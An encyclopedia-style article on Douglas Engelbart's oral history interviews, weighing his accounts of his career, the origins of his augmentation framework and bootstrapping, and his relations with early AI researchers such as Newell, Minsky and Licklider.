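# Douglas Engelbart's oral history interviews and his own account of his aims

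## Engelbart's career and the interviews he gave

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American electrical engineer whose laboratory built the computer mouse and an early networked system for writing, linking and sharing documents. He regarded both as by-products of his pursuit of "augmentation", his word for raising people's ability to understand and solve complex problems by improving their tools, language, methods and training together. From 1986 on, he explained this aim and how he had come to it in several oral histories, which are recorded interviews about past events that are then transcribed and often edited. He was sixty-one at the first interview, and some of the events he described had happened more than forty years earlier.

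### The career in outline

Engelbart grew up near Portland, Oregon, and began studying electrical engineering at Oregon State College in 1942. Radar drew him to the subject. In the first of his Stanford interviews, Stanford University's *Douglas Engelbart* (1986), he recalled a rumour at his high school that the Navy kept the radar textbooks in vaults and searched the trainees when they left class. The Navy drafted him in 1944, trained him as an electronics technician and sent him to the Philippines for about a year. He finished his degree in 1948 and took a job at the Ames Laboratory, a government centre for aeronautical research south of San Francisco, where he helped install and maintain electrical systems for the wind tunnels. In the winter of 1950–51 he decided to devote his career to helping people cope with complex and urgent problems, and left for the University of California at Berkeley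 because engineers there were building a computer.

His doctorate had little to do with that decision. Engelbart made small coils of gas-filled glass tubing that could hold digital information as patterns of glow and no glow, and shift it along. He hoped the patents would earn him enough to do the research he really wanted, and in 1956 he formed a company, Digital Techniques, with two graduate students and money from a wealthy San Francisco family. The next spring the backers asked for an outside opinion. In the second interview, Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987), he recalled suggesting the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) himself, and said its engineers reported that transistors and other solid-state parts would beat his gas tubes. The backers withdrew. He gave up on the business and joined SRI before the end of the year.

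SRI, in Menlo Park, was a contract research organisation whose departments got no budget from above and had to sell projects to outside sponsors. Stanford's trustees appointed its board, but by Engelbart's account it had little other connection to the university. Relying on outside sponsors suited him. A junior professor needed his department's approval for his research, and a company employee needed his management's, but SRI gave him "a chance to approach almost anybody in the world" for money. He spent his first years there working on magnetic parts for computers, then used a small Air Force grant and some of SRI's own funds to write a report setting out his program, which he finished in 1962.

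Larger funding came from ARPA, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which paid for much of the early work on computer networks and artificial intelligence. ARPA opened a computing office in January 1963 under J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted people to work with computers interactively and believed in time sharing, in which many people use one computer at once. Engelbart remembered "standing at the door" with his report and a proposal.

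The Augmentation Research Center (ARC) grew out of this and had 47 people at its peak, according to *A Lifetime Pursuit* by Engelbart's daughter, Christina Engelbart. Its main product was NLS, the oN-Line System. The abbreviation goes back to a pair of programs, one on-line and one off-line, that would both have been abbreviated "OLTS". Engelbart used their second letters, N and F, to tell them apart, and later dropped the T. He also made a few sketches of the mouse, which Bill English, the laboratory's chief engineer, built for a comparison of pointing devices. The mouse won the comparison.

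On 9 December 1968 Engelbart and his staff showed NLS to more than a thousand computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco. He worked the system from the stage for ninety minutes, using the mouse, linked text and live video of colleagues in the laboratory. ARC became the second site on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but lost its backing in the 1970s. In 1977 SRI sold NLS to Tymshare, a computer services company, which renamed it Augment and hired Engelbart. McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft maker, bought Tymshare in 1984. Engelbart later left to found the Bootstrap Institute with Christina. The institute took its name from "bootstrapping", his method of having a group use the tools it builds so that each improvement helps make the next.

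Sources disagree on the dates at the end of Engelbart's career. Christina Engelbart dates both his departure from McDonnell Douglas and the founding of the institute to 1989, and the biographical note at the Online Archive of California gives the same year for the institute. In an essay published after his death, the Computer History Museum wrote that he retired from Tymshare in 1986 and started the institute in 1988. In 1994 Engelbart described about four years of makeshift arrangements inside McDonnell Douglas, which fits Christina Engelbart's dates better than a retirement in 1986.

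### The recordings

Judy Adams and Henry Lowood, a curator in Stanford's libraries, recorded four interviews with Engelbart between December 1986 and April 1987. The first was on 19 December and the second on 14 January. The catalogue record, Stanford Historical Society's *Englebart, Douglas* (1987), misspells his name and lists thirteen sound files and one text file. Cota's *Douglas Engelbart* (1997), a page of appendices, linked to transcripts of all four interviews. The series page, Stanford University's *Stanford and the Silicon Valley* (1998), credits the editing to Thierry Bardini, a communication scholar who later wrote a book about Engelbart. Lowood also taped Engelbart talking through his papers. The two cassettes are listed first in the first box in MouseSite's *Engelbart Finding Aid*.

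Lowood told Engelbart, "One of our interests is the history of the Silicon Valley," and his questions kept returning to companies, patents, investors and Stanford. Engelbart said he had not felt there was anything special about the area in 1948 and had not known about William Shockley's transistor laboratory. Asked which firms he had approached with his inventions, he recalled that he had nearly gone to Hewlett-Packard. David Packard had quickly resolved a complication over his patents: whatever Engelbart disclosed in his first six months would be his, and everything after that would be the company's. Driving home, Engelbart stopped in Redwood City to telephone the head of research, Barney Oliver, and make sure that the firm meant to go into digital technology. Oliver said, "Not a chance," and Engelbart did not take the job. He also remembered a polite letter from Dean Joseph Pettit of Stanford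 in 1957, saying that computers were a service activity with no place in the engineering curriculum.

These stories are useful to a historian of the region, but they take up interview time. The first session ends before Engelbart reaches SRI, and the second stops in the mid-1960s, when his group was still storing its text on punched paper tape. The mouse comes up once, in one of Lowood's questions. Adams tended to ask how Engelbart's ideas had grown, with questions such as whether he had kept a journal, whether any teacher had been a model for him, and what had kept the dream alive. Readers learn much more about Engelbart as a young engineer with no plan than about the laboratory that made him famous.

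Jon Eklund of the National Museum of American History had a different purpose. He interviewed Engelbart on video at the Cosmos Club in Washington on 4 May 1994, when Engelbart had just won that year's Computerworld Smithsonian Award. The transcript, the Smithsonian Institution's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994), mentions the award in its heading. Eklund covered Engelbart's early life quickly, then asked about the work that had earned the award, including the mouse, the keyboards played in chords and the 1968 demonstration. He also brought up the Alto, which the museum had on display. The Alto was a 1973 personal computer from Xerox PARC, the research centre that had hired many of Engelbart's staff.

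Engelbart kept steering the conversation away from his inventions. When Eklund asked whether 1968 had been the high point of the work at SRI, he answered that it was "just along the way". When Eklund remarked that computers were still too hard to use, Engelbart told him to re-examine his assumptions, and pointed out that if ease of use had been the test, everybody would still be riding tricycles. Because the interview celebrated past inventions, he had few chances to talk about what organisations ought to do next, but he used the ones he had.

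Computer History Museum's *Augmenting Human Intellect 35 Years Later* (1997, catalogue number 102638928) covers much of the same ground, but it is a lecture rather than an oral history. Engelbart, English, and two other veterans of the laboratory, Charles Irby and Jeff Rulifson, spoke on 12 November 1997. The recording runs for an hour and three-quarters, and the museum files it under "Talk". The speakers chose what to leave out, with no interviewer to stop them and ask which year something happened or who else was in the room. However, the lecture includes Engelbart's three colleagues describing their own parts of the work, with English discussing the pointing devices and Irby explaining how the demonstration combined text with graphics.

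Engelbart also discussed his life in several later interviews. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, Nobuyuki Hayashi spoke with him in Tokyo in November 1998, and Brad Reddersen interviewed him for a broadcast in April 2007. Kim (2000) interviewed him for a programmers' magazine in *A Conversation With Doug Engelbart*, and Landau and Clegg published their dialogues with him as a book, *The Engelbart Hypothesis*. Frode Hegland recorded *A Fireside Chat with Doug Engelbart* at Engelbart's home in July 2000 and warned listeners that he would not edit out Engelbart's inconsistencies and mistakes.

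### Memory, motive and typing errors

Engelbart is the best witness to his own intentions. Only he could have described the Sunday in 1957 when he lay awake from five in the morning, talked it over with his wife and then rang his partners to say he was leaving the company, because he could not give up what he called his dream. His account of his aim is also consistent from one interview to the next. In 1986 he said that the world's problems were growing more complex and more urgent at the same time, beyond what people could cope with, and he said so again in nearly the same words in 1994.

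The consistency of Engelbart's account is some evidence for it, but the account comes only from him. He had also told the story before these interviews. *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, a talk he gave in January 1986, traced his work back to a vision and a commitment in early 1951, and Adams mentions a conversation before the taping began. His daughter's biography of him is not an independent source, since she was his business partner for many years and presumably learned much of it from him. She writes that he enlisted in the Navy and served two years in the Philippines, whereas he twice said that he was drafted, and remembered about one year overseas.

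He had more trouble with dates and quantities, and he said so. Asked when he got his doctorate, he first accepted 1955, then leaned towards 1956 because he remembered telling people that it had taken five years, and then said it was funny that the matter had gone "foggy in my mind". His daughter gives 1955. In December 1986 he said that the departing backers of Digital Techniques had given the partners a week's extra pay, but by the middle of January he said it was a couple of weeks. He told Stanford that the best computer he could have used as a student ran for five minutes between failures, and told Eklund that the one he saw at UCLA, very likely the same machine, ran for fifteen. These discrepancies don't affect the gist of his stories, but a date that rests on his word alone is an estimate.

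Engelbart's interviews sometimes include details that can be used to check what he remembered. One of his favourite memories was of reading Vannevar Bush's 1945 article "As We May Think", about an imaginary desk for storing and linking documents, in a Red Cross library on the island of Leyte. He was "pretty sure" he had seen it in *Life*. When Lowood mentioned the *Atlantic Monthly*, Engelbart objected that early September was too soon for that magazine to have reached Leyte. But he had also said that his ship left San Francisco on the day Japan surrendered (14 August there), that it spent thirty-eight days at sea, and that he then waited a week or more on another island. By that account, he reached the library at the end of September at the earliest. His reason for ruling out the *Atlantic* was therefore mistaken, though he may well be right about *Life*.

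It is even harder to establish from Engelbart's interviews what other people were thinking. In 1987 he recalled his hope that Licklider would fund him, thinking that Licklider could surely not refuse someone who wanted the same things. In 1994 he said Licklider had talked of having to give him money "just out of embarrassment", and added that he later learned from others that Licklider privately doubted anything would come of it. Christina Engelbart also describes doubts, revealed in loose talk at a cocktail party, but she attributes them to Licklider's colleagues. Contracts can confirm the funding, but the only evidence for Licklider's embarrassment is hearsay.

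The interviews can also correct published accounts. Lowood had read in more than one place that Robert Taylor, a psychologist who later ran ARPA's computing office, began the agency's support for Engelbart. Engelbart's account shows how this mistake could have arisen. Taylor was still at NASA when he found $80,000 for the laboratory, and he moved to ARPA afterwards. Lowood also knew that memory needed checking against written records. When Engelbart could not say how he had first met his Air Force sponsor, Lowood suggested that he look in his journal while they were "going over the draft".

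The transcripts also contain typing errors. In the online Stanford transcripts, "charge" appears as "cHRGe" and "discharge" as "discHRGe", probably through some automatic replacement, and Berkeley's computer, the CalDiC, appears as "Caldex". Readers can check the Stanford transcripts against the sound files. The Smithsonian transcript is far rougher. Licklider's name is typed as if it were two people's, "JCR and Rip Liner", so a search for it finds nothing. Xerox PARC is "socks parks", Ames is "Haines Laboratory", and Engelbart's colleague Hew Crane is "Hue Krane". Bracketed question marks replace words the typist could not make out, and the text breaks off in the middle of one of Eklund's sentences.

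Mistakes that make sense are harder to spot than these. In the Smithsonian text, Engelbart recalls that at SRI he had to put his own interests aside and "start working for a new board", which reads like institutional history. Seven years earlier, describing the same months to Adams and Lowood, he had said that he needed to earn his "room and board". The "new board" is almost certainly a mistranscription of the same phrase in his interview with Eklund.

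## How he told the story of his aims

### The search for a goal

Engelbart traced his life's work to a drive to work at the Ames Laboratory on 10 or 11 December 1950, when he was twenty-five and had just got engaged. He told Lowood and Adams (1986), in *Douglas Engelbart, Interview 1*, that he tried to think about the day's work and found nothing exciting in it, or in the rest of the week. By the time he arrived, he had realised that he had no goals beyond getting married and living happily ever after. This embarrassed him, and that night he began looking for professional goals.

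Engelbart started by requiring that his work pay enough to live on reasonably well. Beyond that, he would try "maximizing how much good I can do for mankind". He considered the crusades he might take up and decided that being a soldier in somebody else's would be a contribution, but not the largest he could make. To help lead one, he would need expertise. If he retrained in economics or sociology, he would be competing, at almost twenty-six, with people who had chosen the subject at eighteen. He would have liked to use his engineering, but doubted that more engineering was what the world most needed.

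Engelbart then considered the odds that a crusade would do any good. It might fail, because its leaders had to persuade many people to do unusual things, raise money without a product to sell, and recruit and manage a staff. It might also succeed and do no good. He remembered reading about people who had rid a region of malaria, after which the population grew, the soil eroded and people starved. The chance of doing good was the chance of success multiplied by the chance that success would be a benefit, and he thought both were low. If each were one in three, for instance, only one crusade in nine would do any good.

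At some point in this search he had what he called a flash. The world's problems, and the means of solving them, were becoming too complex, while there was less time to solve them. He multiplied complexity by urgency to measure what institutions faced, and concluded that the result had passed what people could cope with. He had no units for either factor, but multiplying them makes sense because people can spend years on a complicated problem that has no deadline, and can deal quickly with a simple emergency. By this measure, if problems become twice as complex and twice as urgent, the burden is four times as great. Anything that improved people's ability to handle such problems would help every crusade, so he no longer had to choose between them.

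This reasoning gave Engelbart a goal, but it didn't lead specifically to computers. Better schools or better government might also help people cope, and he did not recall comparing these alternatives. The idea of using a computer came to him as a picture of himself at a large screen full of symbols, operating the machine with knobs, levers and buttons. He knew from radar that electronics could draw on a screen and respond to a knob, though he admitted he "didn't know how the computer worked". Within hours he had also pictured colleagues in other rooms working closely together at similar screens connected to the same computer. His crusade still faced the odds he had worked out for other crusades, since he too would have to raise money without a product to sell and persuade people to share an unusual goal.

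### Hours or months

In his 1994 Smithsonian Institution interview with Eklund, Engelbart said he spent three or four months looking for a career goal and committed himself in February or March. He had given Lowood and Adams a faster version in 1986, saying that the image of the screen came "within an hour". The accounts are compatible, because the hour covers only the time between his flash of insight about complexity and urgency and his picture of the screen. He didn't tell Lowood and Adams how long he had been thinking about crusades before the flash. In both accounts, the sudden insight followed a deliberate search.

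Engelbart's accounts differ on the order of events. In 1986 he described the goal, the image and the decision as following one another in a rush. In 1994 he first placed the commitment before the image. Then, when Eklund asked whether he had worked with computers, he said he had just read a book, which gave him the image, and had then said, "Okay, I commit." He mentioned no such book to Lowood and Adams, although he did tell them about a short talk he had given as a student on one of the early computers. In 1994 he also described higher stakes, with a growing probability of "global disaster" if people's ability to cope did not improve.

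Engelbart told a much earlier version of the story on 24 May 1962, in *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (Engelbart, 1962). He asked Bush for permission to quote "As We May Think" and told him a little about himself. He wrote that he had worked at Moffett Field, the site of the Ames Laboratory, "until 1951, when I got fed up with my goalless role". He said he had then formulated the goal he was still pursuing, and for years had met almost nothing but negative reactions to it.

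This letter is the best evidence for the outline of his story, because he wrote it twenty-four years before the first Stanford interview, when he had no laboratory or reputation to protect. The date of 1951 also fits a search that began in December and ended in February or March. But the letter doesn't mention the engagement, the comparison of crusades or the picture of linked screens, so those details depend on what he remembered decades later.

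### What he owed to Vannevar Bush

The same letter is the earliest account of his reading on Leyte, which he dated to the autumn of 1945. Bush's *As We May Think* (1945) appeared twice that year, in the July *Atlantic Monthly* and, in abridged form, in *Life* in September. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The MIT/Brown Vannevar Bush Symposium* dates Engelbart's discovery of the article to September and identifies the magazine as *Life*. Autumn fits better with the length of his voyage, and by then either magazine could have reached the library. The letter does not show which one he read, because he named the *Atlantic* only as the source of the passages he wanted to quote.

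It is hard to tell how Bush's article influenced Engelbart. In 1986 he remembered "being thrilled" by the idea of helping people think and work in that way, and telling others about it. When Lowood asked whether Bush had appealed to him because he already had a problem in mind, Engelbart answered that he was "still the naive drifter". He does not mention Bush in his account of December 1950, but he does mention a book he read during the war, which he attributed to William James, about making the most of one's life. He said it had taught him that everything has a first step and gave him the courage to write to universities.

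Bush's name does not appear in the Smithsonian transcript. That proves little, because Eklund moved quickly through the early years and Engelbart referred him to a separate video for part of the story.

Engelbart made his strongest claim for Bush's influence in the letter, where he wrote that the article had "probably influenced me quite basically". He had rediscovered it about three years earlier and was startled to see how closely his own direction matched the one Bush had described. But he was guessing about his own mind, and he was writing to a man whose permission he needed. The Institute also finds no sign of the article in his work until about 1959 or 1960, when he dug out a copy and wrote notes in its margins.

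He had begun building aids to his own thinking before then. His 1962 report describes a filing system that he had developed and used for eight years, since about 1954. He wrote facts, ideas and worries on small cards, recorded their subjects as notches around the edges, and used a needle to sort out the cards he wanted. Bush may have given him the idea in 1945, but nothing from the intervening years shows it. Bush's later influence is much better documented. By 1962 Engelbart considered Bush's article the best published source of examples for his own argument, and he copied its entire description of the imaginary desk into his report.

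### The framework of 1962

In his letter to Bush, Engelbart called that report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), "the public debut of a dream". Its first page contains the argument he later traced to his search for a goal, that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population and production and that solutions were becoming more urgent. He had also opened the program description enclosed with the letter by writing that people faced "ever more complex and urgent problems". A note on Hypothesis (2022), a web annotation service, dates a version of that description to 12 December 1961. He had therefore written the argument down within eleven years of the winter in which he said he had thought of it.

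In 1986 Engelbart remembered thinking about what organisations and institutions could cope with. In his 1962 report, however, he did not multiply complexity by urgency, and he emphasised individuals, proposing to improve "the intellectual effectiveness of the individual human being".

He worked the framework out largely alone. He told Adams and Lowood (1987), in *Douglas Engelbart, Interview 2*, that he had tried to explain his ideas to specialists in information retrieval, one of whom kept insisting that he was just giving their field fancy names. He concluded that work that fits no existing framework needs its own, or other people will distort it to fit theirs. At one point he was discouraged because people had already put so much invention into language and customs that it seemed "almost brash" to expect electronics to add anything significant. He regained his confidence by going back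 to his earlier study of changes in scale, from which he had learned that a large enough change in quantity nearly always becomes a change in kind.

The framework starts from the idea that nobody tackles a complex problem with bare senses, muscles and brain. People rely on what Engelbart called augmentation means, and he sorted these into four classes:

- Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
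- Language covers both the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them.
- Methodology is the set of methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organises work on a problem.
- Training is the conditioning that makes someone skilled enough to use the other three.

Engelbart treated a trained person and the means that person uses as a single system, and he wanted to improve that system. He called it H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

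Engelbart's example of writing a memo shows how the parts interact. He pointed out that the memo is a concept with a name, and so belongs to language. The methodology consists of planning the memo, developing the subject, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it, and deciding when to do each. The pencil and the typewriter are artifacts, and the writer has had to learn to use all of these.

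Engelbart then imagined changing one artifact, the typewriter. The new machine would print an invisible code along with each letter, and a wire would connect it to a pencil-shaped reader. When the writer ran the reader along a line of an old draft, the machine would retype that line in the new draft.

At first, a tool that makes drafts easier to rearrange only saves typing. But a writer who can rearrange a draft easily can put thoughts down in any order and follow a more complicated line of thought without losing it. It then becomes worthwhile to keep special files of material to draw on, and to adopt procedures that would have been too much trouble before. A small change to a tool alters how people plan and what they can attempt. Most of the gain comes from the new ways of working, which is why Engelbart wanted to redesign the four means together.

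He also tried making a tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, he had to make his letters larger if he hurried, and his arm got tired. He argued that a civilisation with only such pencils would keep different records, do fewer calculations and develop different concepts. He was extending a hypothesis associated with the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. Engelbart proposed that the means of handling written symbols shape both language and thought. The experiment showed that a clumsy pencil slows down writing, but the effects on a civilisation are conjecture, and he offered the experiment only as intuitive support.

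The linked screens also appear in the report. Engelbart presented much of his vision there as fiction, in which a researcher named Joe demonstrates a future system to a visitor. Joe describes several people working on the same material from connected stations, and calls this a "bonus feature" that had not been easy to foresee. He estimates that three people working this way are perhaps ten times as effective as three without computers, though this figure is part of the fiction. Joe's remark about foresight is not an admission by Engelbart, but it fits poorly with Engelbart's recollection that colleagues at linked screens had been part of the picture within hours. The report shows that he had the idea by 1962, but the only evidence that he had it in 1951 is his own account.

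### Bootstrapping

Engelbart's research plan followed from the framework. His researchers would be building aids for people with complex intellectual problems, and they should be the first users because they had such problems themselves. He called this the "regenerative feature" of the program, and wrote of one group "lifting itself by the bootstraps". He recommended starting with four to six people who would develop tools for their own computer programming. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but now he thought the improvement would be obvious if the tools worked. He thought the researchers should bring in more science only if they saw no clear gains after a year or so.

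When Lowood asked in 1987 how he had known where to begin, Engelbart answered "bootstrapping" and gave text editing as an example. His group constantly wrote reports, memos and programs. If they first built a text editor, they could use it for all of these, including writing its successor. He contrasted this with colleagues who built things just to show sponsors. He used to ask those colleagues, "Well, what do you learn by that?"

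Engelbart's first ARPA money came on the condition that his group use a large computer in Santa Monica, which was available for only a couple of hours a day and kept crashing. Researchers could test programs on it but could not do a day's work with it, which made bootstrapping nearly impossible. Engelbart said the arrangement "just didn't fit the bootstrapping thing at all".

The method became practical once the group had its own computer with a display, though it was still laborious. To edit a document, a user loaded the editing program, read in the text from punched paper tape, made the changes and punched a new tape. If the machine crashed, the user had to start again from the last tape. To save space on the screen, Engelbart let lines break in the middle of words, because he found the eye could follow them well enough. When Licklider visited, he refused to believe this was deliberate.

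The group also developed a way of editing away from the screen, which they kept until 1968. Engelbart marked up a printed draft, and his secretary typed a description of the changes onto tape. The computer then made all the changes at once. Each instruction pointed to a place in the original draft, so an early change didn't throw off the later ones. He claimed that this took her much less time than the best word processor of 1987 would have, because the text did not keep shifting while she worked. He gave no measurements, but the story shows what he hoped to learn from bootstrapping, since daily use had led him to a new method as well as a new tool.

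### From individuals to organisations

By 1994 Engelbart had regrouped the four means into two. The tool system was all the technology, hardware and software. The human system was everything else that people have to learn and work with, including language, methods, conventions and customs. This division does not match the older one exactly. He told Eklund that the human system included clothes and facilities, which he would have counted as artifacts in 1962.

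He drew the two systems as the axes of a graph, with technology on the horizontal axis and changes in people and organisations on the vertical. He placed present-day organisations near the origin. They could expect enormous advances in technology, but an organisation that went "puttering along that x-axis" without changing its ways of working would get little from them. Nobody knew which path across the graph was best, or where an organisation ought to be in five or twenty years. He thought universities could not find this out, and that it would take outposts in real organisations to do so.

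One of Engelbart's stories illustrates a move along both axes. One of his best programmers had NLS from the day he arrived, but it did him no good until he changed his method. NLS let people arrange text in a hierarchy, hide the lower levels and move whole branches around. The programmer told Engelbart, "I don't think that way", and said that Engelbart wasn't going to make him start. Engelbart let him be. After working there for a while, the programmer noticed how easy it was to tuck details away and rearrange them, began writing his programs in the same form, and became a convert.

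The graph applies the old argument about the memo and the typewriter on a larger scale, and "collective IQ" similarly extends Engelbart's earlier idea of "intelligence amplification". He had accepted that term for his goal in 1962, on the understanding that the person would be no cleverer and the greater intelligence would belong to the whole system of the person and the means they used. In 1994 he spoke of making organisations more capable of coping, and added, "now I call it boosting their collective IQ's". The following year he gave a talk at MIT called "The Strategic Pursuit of Collective IQ". He did not offer Eklund a test or scale for collective IQ, so the phrase is better understood as a name for his aim than as a quantity.

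His idea of bootstrapping had grown in the same way. In the 1962 plan, researchers improved their own tools and passed the results on to a second group, who turned them into practical systems for the outside world. In 1994 he wanted organisations to do the bootstrapping themselves. Six to ten of them, preferably of different kinds, would form a consortium and together spend half a million dollars a year at first. Besides contributing money, they would send their own people to work in the consortium, try out advanced ways of working together, and use what they learned to improve their home organisations.

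The idea of a consortium may date back to Engelbart's time at SRI. In 1987 he mentioned an early SRI proposal for an augmentation program with industrial sponsors, apparently several at once, though the transcript's typist was unsure of the key word. He said that the pilot projects at Tymshare, McDonnell Douglas and some of their customers, which ran until about 1988, never had the bootstrapping structure he wanted. In 1994 he was still trying to start the first consortium.

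## What he said about artificial intelligence researchers

### The approach to Newell

While Engelbart was working out his framework, he looked for allies among researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and information retrieval. He approached a group at RAND, a government-funded research organisation in Santa Monica, where Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had been programming computers to reason. He told Lowood and Adams that RAND recruiters had sought him out at Berkeley at about the time he finished his doctorate, and that he had turned them down because he thought enough engineers were already going into missiles.

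Engelbart described approaching Newell in a single sentence of his January 1987 interview with Adams and Lowood. He said he "tried to talk with Newell", but the group could not see why anyone would build something special for people if machines were going to be so smart. He gave no date, though the story falls between his first Air Force funding in 1959 and the 1962 report. He did not say how long they talked, and he attributed the opinion to "them", not to Newell in particular.

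Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, also wrote that AI researchers were not interested in his ideas, but she drew heavily on Engelbart's recollections. She added that he then came across a RAND report on managing research, in which J. L. Kennedy and G. H. Putt warned that people starting a new discipline would have trouble with specialists in the old ones and would have to build their own conceptual framework. The report helped persuade him to carry on without RAND's researchers. Newell's interests also broadened, and he later worked with scientists at Xerox PARC on the psychology of using computers.

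### The case for smarter machines

The objection is stronger than Engelbart's one sentence suggests. By 1956 Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that could prove theorems in logic. If a machine could already do one kind of reasoning, researchers might teach it others. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, later cited the program in *Why People Think Computers Can't* against the common belief that computers only seem to think. He blamed some of this doubt on the computer's origins. Engineers had built the first machines for huge numerical calculations, and so regarded them as good for nothing else.

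Many AI researchers expected this to happen soon. Darrach (1970), a magazine journalist, quoted Minsky as predicting a machine that would reach "genius level" within months of starting to educate itself. Others in the field told Darrach that Minsky's timetable was optimistic and estimated fifteen years instead. But they all agreed that such a machine would come and that it could wipe out war and poverty. These are a journalist's reports from about a decade after Engelbart approached RAND, so they show what the field came to expect rather than what Newell told Engelbart.

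If those expectations were right, Engelbart's program looked like a poor use of effort. He wanted people to learn new skills and organisations to change how they worked, which would take decades. A sufficiently intelligent machine might understand ordinary requests, so its users would need no training. In 1950 Engelbart had looked for a contribution that would help with every crusade. A machine that could solve hard problems of any kind would also do that, perhaps faster than he could improve people's ability to solve them.

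None of the three interviews from 1986, January 1987 and 1994 records a reply to Newell. The closest Engelbart came was in the 1962 report, where he wrote that a person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". He thought that dozens of disciplines could improve the tools and methods people use, and that each improvement would lead to others. On this view, people were using their intelligence poorly and could gain a lot without waiting for more of it. This is a good reason to start work on augmentation, but it doesn't rule out a machine that could do the whole job alone.

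Licklider, who later funded Engelbart, had published a different answer in 1960. He accepted that machines might one day do much of the thinking alone, and asked what people should do in the meantime. He cited an estimate that AI would not solve militarily significant problems by itself until 1980. In a passage reprinted in *Dead Media Beat* (2012), he wrote that this left five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Even ten years of use would have justified the work.

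Licklider also argued that computers of the time could handle only problems that somebody had already formulated. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he wanted them to help people work out what to ask, and he noted that some problems could not be formulated without a computer's help. This argument fits the problems that concerned Engelbart. In his dialogues with Landau and Clegg, Engelbart described choosing a goal for a crusade, organising it and guarding against its side effects as three separate complex problems. A smarter machine could help with each, but people would still have to agree on what they wanted.

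At a 1995 symposium in honour of Vannevar Bush, Engelbart complained that people were still "automating what you used to do" instead of moving into a new domain. The transcript, *Vannevar Bush Symposium 1995 Closing Panel* (1995), shows that he was talking about commercial software and the demand that it be easy to learn, not replying to Newell.

### The exchange with Minsky

In the best-known story about Engelbart and AI, Minsky announces that he and his colleagues are going to make machines intelligent, and even conscious. Engelbart replies that this is a lot to do for the machines, and asks, "What are you going to do for the people?"

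The earliest known version of the story is in *Out of Control*, a 1994 book by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, which Markoff (2015) quotes at length in *The Transhuman Condition*. Kelly was not there, and he did not attribute the story to either man. He wrote that they "are reputed" to have had this conversation when they met at MIT in the 1950s, and that the people who usually told it were engineers trying to make computers friendlier. The story was therefore already a favourite of one side when Kelly printed it. Kelly took Minsky's side and asked what people were going to do for the machines.

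The date is also doubtful. Engelbart spent the 1950s in California, and when he applied to SRI, a friend there advised him to keep quiet about his ideas if he wanted the job. He could still have met Minsky at a conference, or later, but he mentions no such meeting in the 1986, January 1987 or 1994 interviews. The question fits his views, which may be why people keep repeating it, but without a witness the story is a legend.

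In another of Markoff's stories, Engelbart demonstrates his project at MIT and Minsky complains that he is wasting research money on a glorified word processor. This must have happened in the 1960s or later, since Engelbart had nothing to demonstrate before then. Markoff does not say who told him the story. The complaint is believable because Engelbart heard it from so many people. He told the Smithsonian Institution that people laughed at the idea of using a whole computer just for editing, and he remembered colleagues at SRI saying they had secretaries to do their typing.

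Historians have since described the two camps as opposites. The Computer History Museum contrasts Engelbart's vision with that of AI researchers who wanted to create "an alternate intelligence", and Markoff sees a difference in ethics as well as in technique. But the people involved were harder to divide into camps. In *Alan Kay interviewed* (1990), a transcript from the television series The Machine that Changed the World, Kay, a computer scientist, recalled that John McCarthy, another founder of AI, was the source of some of the competing ideas of the late 1950s. McCarthy had proposed both time sharing and an "advice-taker", a program that would find information for its user. Kay also named Minsky as an adviser to Ivan Sutherland, whose 1962 drawing program, Sketchpad, inspired a generation of researchers in interactive computing.

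At SRI, the artificial intelligence researchers worked down the hall from Engelbart's laboratory. Bill Duvall, a young programmer, began on the team building Shakey, a wheeled robot designed to plan its own actions. According to Markoff, the robot disappointed Duvall because it stood still for minutes while it computed its next action, and it often broke down or drained its batteries soon after it started. Duvall moved to Engelbart's laboratory.

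### What he owed to AI

Engelbart's own remarks about AI were friendlier than the stories about him. In 1986 he told Lowood and Adams that his idea of storing a person's concepts in a computer's memory, with the relationships between them, grew out of his earlier "little introduction to the AI stuff." Statements on paper follow one another in a fixed order, but each item in a computer's memory can carry the addresses of any number of related items, so a program can follow whichever connection the reader wants.

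That influence was considerable, because linked and rearrangeable statements became the core of NLS. Engelbart did not name the AI work he had in mind. Early AI programs, including the theorem prover by Newell, Shaw and Simon, were built on linked lists of symbols, so he may have learned something from the same group that saw no need for his project. In 1994 he told Eklund about the same idea, that a computer can show relationships that paper cannot, but did not mention AI. The evidence for the influence is therefore a single remark, though he had little reason to invent it.

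Engelbart had also started from some of the same interests as the artificial intelligence researchers. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he got out of advanced differential equations to study logic in the philosophy department, where he was the only engineer in the class. He was intrigued that a computer could manipulate symbolic logic. Newell and his colleagues used that ability to have a machine find proofs, whereas Engelbart hoped it would help a person with the more formal kinds of reasoning.

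In the January 1987 interview, Engelbart spoke warmly of Charlie Rosen, who started AI research at SRI. The two met when General Electric tried to recruit Engelbart, and they became friends after Rosen arrived at SRI during Engelbart's first year there. Rosen was a physicist with no background in computers. Engelbart said Rosen was excited by the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt had invented at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory as a simple model of a network of brain cells. Rosen found the money to build one.

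Engelbart explained to Adams and Lowood that each unit receives several signals of different strengths and fires if their sum is high enough. In the usual notation, a unit with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ reaches a threshold. With weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3, for example, it fires only if the first signal arrives along with at least one of the others. Training adjusts the unit according to whether it contributed to a good result. Engelbart remembered the thresholds changing, while textbooks usually describe changes to the weights, but he had the principle right. He called it "a very reasonable model" of how neurons work.

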